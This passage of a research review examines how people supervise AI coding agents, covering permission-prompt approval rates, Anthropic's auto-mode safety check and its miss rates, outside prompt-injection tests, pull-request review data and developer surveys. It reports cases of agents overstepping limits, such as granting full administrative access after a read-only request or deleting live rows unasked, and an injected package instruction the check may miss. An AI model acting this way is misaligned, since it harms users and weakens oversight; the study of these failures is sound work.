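| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review the commands the check allowed would have added very little. Testers refused 15% of the commands the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to spot.

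Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may explain the drop, which would fit the higher override rate among doctors who received the most kidney alerts. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the rate may have dropped because the testers who got through 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest.

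It is also unclear whether long sessions made testers worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve. To separate the two, Anthropic would have to report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If that rate was 3%, the same as the share of prompts that Claude Code users refuse, the testers' sensitivity, *d*′, was about 0.8. That is higher than the 0.3 for the car buyers described earlier, who judged asking prices with an AI's help. On that assumption, the testers could recognise danger to some extent but needed far too much evidence before refusing.

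Under the decision rule, very little evidence of serious harm should be enough to refuse a command. Suppose the developer loses a minute if she refuses a harmless command and 90 hours if she approves one that deletes the order table. She should then refuse whenever the chance that the command will delete the table is above about 1 in 5,400.

This result calls for caution because Anthropic makes the check and has a commercial interest in customers trusting it. The report doesn't list the dangerous commands or say who chose them, so they may resemble those Anthropic designed the check to catch. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own data is at risk might read more carefully, although people who know they are being evaluated usually have a reason to be careful too.

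The finding about people is more convincing than the one about the check. Permission prompts would be a good defence only if testers were several times more careful on their own projects than in the test. The check's 89% result depends heavily on which commands the test included.

### Testing the automated check elsewhere

Auto mode uses a second AI model to review the agent's actions and block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

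Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

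Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill, caution and the kind of work they did. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Manual approval would look safer whenever the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic doesn't report either rate. A model graded the sessions, and its mistakes could also have favoured one group.

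Anthropic paid two outside firms to attack the system. Apollo Research tried synthetic attacks, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but the models themselves were resisting almost every attack, so there were few left for the check to stop. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

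An independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, was much less favourable. It ran auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the check missed as many as 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and that 36.8% of actions were outside the check's scope. The test was run in the spring, before Anthropic strengthened the check. Unclear permission is also a harder problem than an obviously dangerous command, but it is common. The developer, for example, asked for a correct sales report and never said whether the agent could rebuild the order table.

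Anthropic had earlier estimated that the check missed 17%. Ji and colleagues describe this as a rate on real traffic, but *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* traces it to 52 selected actions in which the agent had done more than it should. If those actions are the source, the check missed nine of them, and the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

Attackers have also had some success since the check became the default. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack by Rehberger, an outside researcher, that worked in three or four of every five runs, though he made only a few.

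### The remaining 11%

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, replied that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He accepts that it is better than constantly asking people to approve commands, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. His main worry is prompt injection. For example, a malicious software package could include instructions for the agent to download files before running the tests. The download command looks ordinary, so he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

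The 11% applies only to dangerous commands. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous by accident, the check would let through one dangerous command in roughly every 90,000 commands. This estimate doesn't cover attackers, who can keep trying until they find a command that gets past the check.

Willison's own answer is to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. The developer can do this by giving the agent only a copy of the order table, which, like a backup, limits the loss from a wrong acceptance.

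Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. Its current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the default in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

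The change seems right for routine commands. People approve almost all of them, catch few of the dangerous ones and probably get worse with practice. The developer can instead focus on the plan and the finished code, which the check doesn't cover.

The change also makes approval figures harder to compare over time. Under auto mode, no person has decided on most of the commands that run without a prompt, and the few commands that do reach a person are unusual. If users refuse 20% of those, they aren't necessarily being more careful than when they approved 97% of prompts.

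### Pushback in recorded sessions

With fewer prompts to answer, users object mainly by writing to the agent, as the developer did when she reported that the duplicates were still there. Researchers have started collecting real sessions that contain such messages. *SWE-chat* (2026) grew from 205 software projects in April 2026 to 707 in September. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. But 5,785 of those sessions come from SWE-chat, so similar findings from the two would not be fully independent.

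The collections define pushback differently. *SWE-chat* counts corrections, rejections and reports that something is broken, and its corrections include messages that supply missing information. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, excludes information that the agent could not have had. A developer who writes "our payment provider sends some orders twice" is pushing back under the first definition but not the second. *SWE-WhatIf* also counts a refused command as a rejection, so its figures mix decisions about whether the agent may run a command with judgements about the code.

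A single mistake can produce many objections. In one session that *SWE-chat* scored at 10 out of 100, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. A pushback rate would count each correction, although the user had found only one error. It would count them the same way if she had been wrong about the setting.

The people in these collections may not be typical either. *SWE-chat* includes developers who agreed to publish their logs, and most of the other sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* come from chat histories in public projects. Companies working on private code could supervise agents differently.

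### What happens to agents' pull requests

Much more evidence exists on the last stage, the review of finished code. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project's code. A maintainer, who is responsible for the project, can merge the changes into the code or close the request unmerged. Most research on agents' pull requests uses the AIDev dataset, which contains 932,791 of them from 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026).

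*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests written by agents, all from projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. Maintainers had merged 6,774 of them, or 61%. *VeeReview* cites a lower merge rate of about 54% for agents' bug fixes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. One comparison it describes found the same for Claude Code among pull requests from the same authors in the same projects, so weaker programmers using agents more doesn't fully explain the gap.

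It would be easy to read the 61% as meaning that maintainers judged 39% of the agents' work to be wrong. Studies such as *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) do count every pull request that someone closed without merging as rejected. But maintainers close pull requests for many other reasons. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected ones by hand:

| Main reason | Share of rejected pull requests |
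|---|---|
| Reviewers abandoned it | At most 44% |
| Problem with the request itself, such as a duplicate or a test that nobody meant to merge | 31% |
| Problem in the code | 22% |
| Problem with the agent, such as ignoring a reviewer's instructions | 2% |

(The paper says reviewers abandoned a majority, but its other three groups add up to 56%.) If the same shares applied to the 11,048 pull requests above, maintainers would have rejected only about 9% of them for problems in the code.

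The true figure is probably higher, because a reviewer who sees bad code may stop replying instead of explaining what is wrong. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which code that didn't work was the main problem among rejected pull requests that had review comments. But reviewers are more likely to comment when there is a fault to describe, so those cases aren't typical of all rejections.

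Projects close some pull requests without judging the fix. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found 14 reasons for rejecting agents' bug fixes. In 17.3% of cases, the project closed the fix because nobody had worked on it for a while. In another 23 cases, the agent failed because of a problem on its provider's side, for example because it couldn't be reached or broke down partway through. In three more, the provider's limit on requests stopped the work.

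### Merging without much review

A merge doesn't prove that anyone made a careful decision either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests that people made with AI in open-source projects and found that most closed without explicit review. Pull requests from contributors with little responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It calculated the share of merges without review separately for each project, and in the typical project this share was close to zero for both agents and people. Both results can be true, because a few large projects that skip review can raise the overall share without changing the share in the typical project.

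Projects seem to have chosen which agent changes to merge without review. They merged without review 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of changes that reorganised code and 25% of bug fixes. For people's changes, the share was 8% to 14% for every type. Reviewing bug fixes more often than tests makes sense if a bad test does less damage than a bad fix. But a weak test can do harm later, as when the shop's test suite passes a fix that leaves the duplicates in place.

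Review rates also depend on who submits the change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave equal weight to each contributor instead of each pull request, so a few prolific contributors seem to account for it. People reviewed less than 30% of the work of the most heavily automated contributors. But they had reviewed only about 50% of these contributors' work in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

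Fast merging is also weak evidence of careless review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged pull requests from all five agents faster, on average, than those from people, but pull requests from four of the agents also drew more comments. The paper suggests that agents may get smaller and better-defined tasks, which reviewers can check quickly.

### A company that doubled its output

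The most detailed record comes from a single software company. In June 2025, its technology chief told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and more than twice as many, 44.3, in April 2026. Other things were changing at the same time, so the researchers also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. This figure is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

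He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. It fell from 91% to 85%, and pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written merged about as often as others by the same author in the same month. But the change matters for studying overrides, because the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. If these rates cover the same period as the output figures, unmerged pull requests rose from about two to nearly seven per developer per month.

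The review behind those merges changed a great deal.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total had also tripled, the number with no human review grew roughly nine times.

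A reviewer's merge rate can stay the same while her decisions get worse. For example, a careful reviewer might receive 90 sound changes and 10 faulty ones, and merge 86 of the sound changes and 2 of the faulty ones. A year later, she receives 84 sound changes and 16 faulty ones, and because she is in a hurry, she merges 80 of the sound changes and 8 of the faulty ones. She merges 88 of 100 changes both times, but the number of faulty changes she merges rises from 2 to 8.

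He and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after merging. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If reviewers had let through many more serious faults, the share should have risen, so this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But growth in new pull requests makes the share look smaller, especially if faults take months to appear. The number of reverts per developer still rose by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. Many faults also never lead to a revert, because developers often repair the code instead.

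Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.1 for features. The extra fixes might be clearing a backlog of old bugs or correcting new AI-written code, but the researchers couldn't tell which without records of the bugs themselves. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. This is weak evidence against the second, more worrying explanation, because it doesn't show whether the fix touched the same files and it misses fixes by other people.

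At least some reviewers were checking the changes before approving them. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022. In older projects the estimated gain was only 12%, which could be due to chance.

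That difference may help explain an earlier, contrary result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in a 2025 trial that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%, and He and colleagues point out that such developers tend to work on mature code. The slowdown suggests that prompting, waiting for and checking the AI took more time than its work saved. But the slowdown can't show whether the developers checked too much or accepted suggestions they should have declined sooner.

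### What the rates measure

Each of these rates measures something narrower than whether people override the right suggestions, and can change for reasons unrelated to their judgement.

| Rate | What it counts | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Steps that a user allowed | Users turning prompts off, or agents proposing riskier steps |
| Interruption | Turns that a user stopped | Slow agents, longer turns or changed plans |
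| Merge | Changes that entered the project | Duplicates, abandoned requests or automatic approval |
| Revert | Merged changes that someone undid | Growing volume, or repairing faults instead of undoing them |
| Later defects | Faults that someone traced to a merged change | How long and how hard people look |

Approval, interruption and merge rates record people's decisions but not how those decisions turned out. Reverts and later defects are outcomes, but only of changes that people accepted. If a developer declines a fix that would have worked, none of these five measures will show the mistake, so a team that tracks them all still can't measure its under-reliance on the agent.

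Software teams can test the changes they decline, whereas judges can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose a team merged 80 of an agent's last 100 changes and declined 20. A colleague who doesn't know which were which tests all 20 declined changes and 20 of the merged ones. Two of the merged changes are faulty, which suggests about eight faulty changes among all 80. Eight of the declined changes would have worked.

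| | Change was sound | Change was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 72 | 8 |
| Declined | 8 | 12 |

The team overrode 60% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.5. The figure of eight faulty merges is a rough estimate, since one more or one fewer faulty merge in the sample would change it by four. The colleague's test must also be better than the one the team first used.

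## What developers and other professionals report

A log shows that a developer approved a command, but not whether she read it or what she was thinking. Researchers can ask her about both in surveys and interviews, but her answers depend on what she noticed, what she remembers and what she is willing to admit.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Half of them used agents every day. The researchers recruited people through social media, referrals and a paid research panel. They rejected almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too fast to have answered carefully. The main results pointed the same way in both recruitment groups, but people who volunteer for a survey about agents may not be typical developers.

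About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. So a developer who reads every changed line of the adding-up function may still approve the command that rebuilds the order table without checking it closely.

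The 61% includes everyone who often skipped close review for at least one of the seven types of action in the survey, so it sounds worse than it is. For any single type, the share of all respondents who often skipped close review ranged from 21% (reading passwords and other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or connected tools). Skipping it can also be sensible for a familiar, harmless command.

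Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line records of changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Developers who knew about the risks tended to review agents' actions less closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because people who approve freely see more go wrong.

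Respondents also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). They most often gave high autonomy for testing and documentation, and least often for planning and security. But differences between activities explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, while differences between developers explained 28%. Most of the remaining 70% could be individual preferences about particular activities, or noise. Some people also choose high numbers on any scale, which would make developers look more different than they are. Still, the result suggests that teams often let personal habit determine how much autonomy an agent gets, even where mistakes would be serious.

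### Why developers step in

More than half of respondents (57%) said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. The developer with the duplicate orders fits the usual pattern, since her agent is working on the wrong function.

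Wu and colleagues also asked what would make people give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, but 59% mentioned changes that would help even if the agent made as many mistakes as before: seeing what it was doing and why (35%), limiting what it could touch (34%) or being able to undo its work (19%). The last figure is surprisingly low, since a mistake does much less harm if it can be undone.

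Most respondents (83%) said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Understanding code they hadn't written ranked as the most demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### Oversight before, during and after the work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an AI agent's work. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

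| Stage | What developers do | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control set in advance | Restrict permissions, forbid certain deletions, write standing instructions | They know little about how the agent works, and some never change the default settings |
| Joint planning | Draft a plan with the agent, split the task up, supply sample code | They can't tell how much detail the agent needs |
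| Monitoring | Glance at the agent's log, stop it if it seems stuck | The agent's explanations sound confident even when wrong, and correcting it midway often fails |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes, run tests, ask another model | The code is unfamiliar, and each new attempt needs a full review |

Developers put a lot of work into planning so they would have less to review and repair later. They rarely monitored agents closely. Several relied on indirect signs that something was wrong, such as an unusually long run. One found that redirecting the agent midway didn't work, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. That fits the evidence that earlier failed attempts can make a model perform worse.

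In the final review, developers relied on four rules of thumb: the agent had done what its plan described, code that passed the tests was correct, skimming would reveal problems, and it was reasonable to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is a fair reason to take shortcuts, but some of these are much better than others.

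Wang and colleagues' experiments showed that it is risky to treat passing tests as proof when the agent wrote the tests. One interviewee had a stricter approach in mind, in which people take full responsibility for the tests and make sure they capture everything the software should do. Passing such tests would be good evidence, but the shop's tests fall far short of that standard.

Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the weakest of the four rules. A developer who doesn't know a programming language has the least chance of catching a mistake in code written in it, so she needs some other reason to think the code is right. One interviewee released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the results matched, although different models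 often make the same errors.

### Learning when to ask

If developers can't watch everything an agent does, it could learn when they want to be consulted. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) began with a survey of 21 engineers, 20 of whom had at least eight years' programming experience. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21) and losing their understanding of the code (12). Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

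The researchers then built Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in based on a developer's past decisions. The developer can set fixed rules, such as never editing a certain folder, which the software enforces regardless of the model's output. For everything else, a statistical model scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has refused similar actions. In the demonstration, Hedwig silently carried out actions scoring above 0.90, carried out but flagged those between 0.20 and 0.90, and asked first about those below 0.20. After several refusals on one file, it asks more often there. The developer can also withdraw trust from one kind of change without resetting the rest.

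Shukla and colleagues tested this on invented developers. A language model judged that a cautious developer would want to be asked about four of 11 changes. Hedwig asked about six, including all four. Claude Code, given written instructions to be cautious, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did. Each system had one run, and Hedwig started with a history of simulated decisions, so the comparison shows little more than that the design can work.

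A bigger problem is that approval may not mean trust. Hedwig infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins once she has approved at least 90% of its actions. Claude Code users as a whole approve more than that, and many probably don't read the prompts. An agent that treated those approvals as trust would check in least often with its least attentive users. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes and whether the code passes its tests. This could help, but Shukla and colleagues haven't shown that Hedwig can distinguish trust from inattention.

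### Confidence and critical thinking

Outside software, a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University links people's confidence to how much critical thinking they report (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*). The researchers collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people in a range of professions. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically, for example by checking facts or the tone of an email, and how much effort that thinking took compared with working without AI.

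People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, point out that people reported more critical thinking when they were confident in their own ability to do the task or to evaluate the AI's answer. General trust in AI made no significant difference.

The survey doesn't show that confidence in AI makes people think less, because the tasks on which people trust AI may also need less thought. Thinking less is sometimes reasonable, since checking isn't worthwhile when the AI is reliable enough and its errors do little harm. Nobody scored the participants' work, so the survey can't show whether their confidence was justified. Self-confidence isn't always good, as the overconfident participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment showed.

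Lee and colleagues also found that people's effort had moved from producing work to checking and adapting it. The reasons participants gave for not thinking critically included time pressure, lack of awareness and unfamiliar subjects. Similarly, the interviewees tended to trust agents in areas they didn't know.

### What people don't know about their own checking

Because people can't report errors they missed, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared participants' ratings of their own work with the defects they caught. Thirty-six participants each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the supplied checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

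Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results, or 39%. They still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect. Their average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed it.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. The difference also appeared when the researchers compared tasks done by the same person. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings hadn't necessarily checked more than others. A manager would learn little by comparing two employees' claims to be thorough, but should take notice if either employee reports checking less than usual.

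In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that exposed the defect, and in five of those they misread it. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to check its work, wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The developer at the shop needs the same sort of test, one that gives a different result if the duplicates are still there.

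After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%, while their confidence hardly changed. Feedback probably helped, but they also had more practice by then, and one said they had begun to suspect a trap.

An obvious failure may help people catch later hidden defects, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had obviously failed on the previous task, but 1 of 11 when it had completed a task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds, a developer's suspicion after a bad fix could disappear as soon as the agent gets the next one right.

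### Where reports and logs agree and clash

The reasons for stepping in are similar in surveys and usage logs. In Anthropic's records, users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing context or a correction, and in Wu and colleagues' survey the top reason was a misunderstood task. The findings on plans are also consistent, since the interviewees spent much of their effort on them and Claude Code users reject them far more often than commands.

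People seem to overestimate how carefully they review commands. For each type of action in Wu and colleagues' survey, at most 36% of respondents said they often approved it without close review. Yet most of Anthropic's professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Some testers may have read the command without seeing the danger, so their approvals don't prove that the survey respondents were wrong about themselves. But 63% of the respondents said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, and these safeguards are weak if people approve as readily as the testers did.

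The surveys also disagree: in one, 57% said they watched and intervened, while the people interviewed in 2025 rarely did. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that their participants had little to watch because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Agents' tasks may have grown longer in the year between the two studies. People may also say they watch when they mostly glance, and neither study measured attention.

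Reports of saved effort need the same caution. Wu and colleagues note that the developers in METR's trial believed AI had sped them up, although it had slowed them down.

### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. Someone who must approve a constant stream of actions gets tired and stops reading them. She also gets less practice because the agent does the work, and she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to spot mistakes, much as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Companies may then train new models on her careless approvals, which would reward output that tired people accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar warning and adds that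 oversight can decay long before a failure reveals it.

The claim about fatigue has reasonable support. For example, Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, although there are other possible explanations. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. Passi and colleagues cite research on deskilling and reduced critical thinking, developers' own accounts, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Reduced connectivity during a task may only mean that the tool did part of the work. They also rely on an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote. The developers in that study felt distant from code they hadn't written, but the researchers interviewed each developer only once and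 so couldn't observe a decline in skill.

Many people worry about losing skills, including the 12 engineers in the Hedwig survey. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that their coding was "getting rusty". In the experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people's experience with agents had no detectable link to how many they fixed. This is some evidence that heavy use of agents doesn't quickly ruin people's judgement. However, 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the heavy users may have started out more skilled. A proper test would measure the same people's unaided work before and after months of using agents. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that few studies even combine data on everyday AI habits with an objective measure of unaided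 reasoning.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

Usage data support a stronger version of the objection. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often, so they may have changed how they supervise without becoming worse at it. Wu and colleagues raise the same possibility to explain why people who know the risks still approve actions without close review. Watching the agent suits the problems developers report most often, because a misreading of the task is usually visible in what the agent does next. It helps less when a defect gives no visible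 sign or a destructive command finishes before the user can react. Developers in the survey who gave agents more autonomy were also no more likely to use safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. A higher interruption rate also doesn't show whether someone can still find a bug alone.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend taking breaks, rotating people between tasks, working regularly without AI, and having supervisors write down their own view before they see the agent's. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or keep up a skill. The developer could do this by tracing where one duplicate order comes from before she reads the agent's diagnosis.

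They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Surveys can't measure this, but Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff. A team could reduce that risk by recording only the total number of errors caught. Before the code went live, the team would also have to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed.

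## Declining suggestions from writing tools

Suppose the duplicate orders affected more than the sales report, and the shop charged some customers twice. The developer drafts an email to them and asks an AI writing tool to polish it. She could test a fix to the report by rerunning it, but no such test can check whether the edited email still promises what she meant to promise or sounds like the shop. The tool could get a refund date wrong, but many of its changes are neither right nor wrong, so the earlier table of right and wrong suggestions covers only part of her work.

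### Facts, meaning and style

What she can check, and when she should decline, depends on the kind of change.

| Kind of suggestion | Example from the email | What she can check it against | When to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | The tool adds that refunds take five days | The payment provider's terms | It is wrong, or it matters and she can't confirm it |
| Change of meaning | "We may have charged you twice" becomes "We charged you twice" | Her draft and what she meant | She doesn't mean the new sentence |
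| Style | "Sorry about this" becomes "We sincerely apologise" | Her taste and the shop's usual tone | She prefers her own version |

Factual claims are the suggestions most like code because they are right or wrong and someone outside the conversation can confirm them, so the earlier decision rule applies. Looking up a refund period takes a minute, but giving customers the wrong one could bring a hundred complaints, so the writer should check it unless she already knows the answer.

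Only someone who knows what the author meant can check whether a suggestion changes the meaning. The best method is to compare the suggested text with the original line by line. If the tool wrote the first draft, there is no original to compare, so the author has to rely on her memory of what she wanted to say.

She can decline a change of style without giving a reason because, as with the choice of whether to count refunded orders, there is no right answer. A change of meaning, however, can look like a change of style. Removing "may have" makes the sentence shorter and more direct, but the shop would then be admitting a mistake it might not have made with every customer.

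### When a grammar edit changes the argument

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise 86 essays that university students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to edit only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The model reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, so the argument no longer makes sense. The revision still reads smoothly enough that a busy author could miss the error.

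The students had also revised their essays themselves. One measure tracked how far the word choice moved from the first draft, with 0 meaning no change. Most students scored 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku averaged 0.48 when asked for a general revision, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, which removed much of the first person.

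Abdulhai and colleagues also gave the models an expert's comments on each essay, including some about its content. A model told to correct only grammar but also given criticisms of the argument has conflicting instructions. This conflict can't fully explain the large changes, because the models also made large changes without the comments. But word counts don't measure changes in meaning, and a few striking examples don't establish how often a grammar edit reverses a claim.

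In a second experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. The 27 who let it write much of the essay were 69% more likely than people without AI to end up neutral on the question. They also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. People chose how much to use the model, though, and those with no strong opinion may have been happier to let it write, which could explain some of the neutral essays.

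### How often writers accept the AI's version

In the largest recent experiment, participants rarely changed the AI's text when asked to correct it until it matched their views. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,501 British adults. Participants gave their opinions on three political proposals by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from one of those three inputs, and the participant edited it.

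Writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and most of those edits were small. When they then chose which paragraph they would use to explain their opinion to someone, they preferred the AI's in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own, so laziness doesn't explain this well. In about half the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

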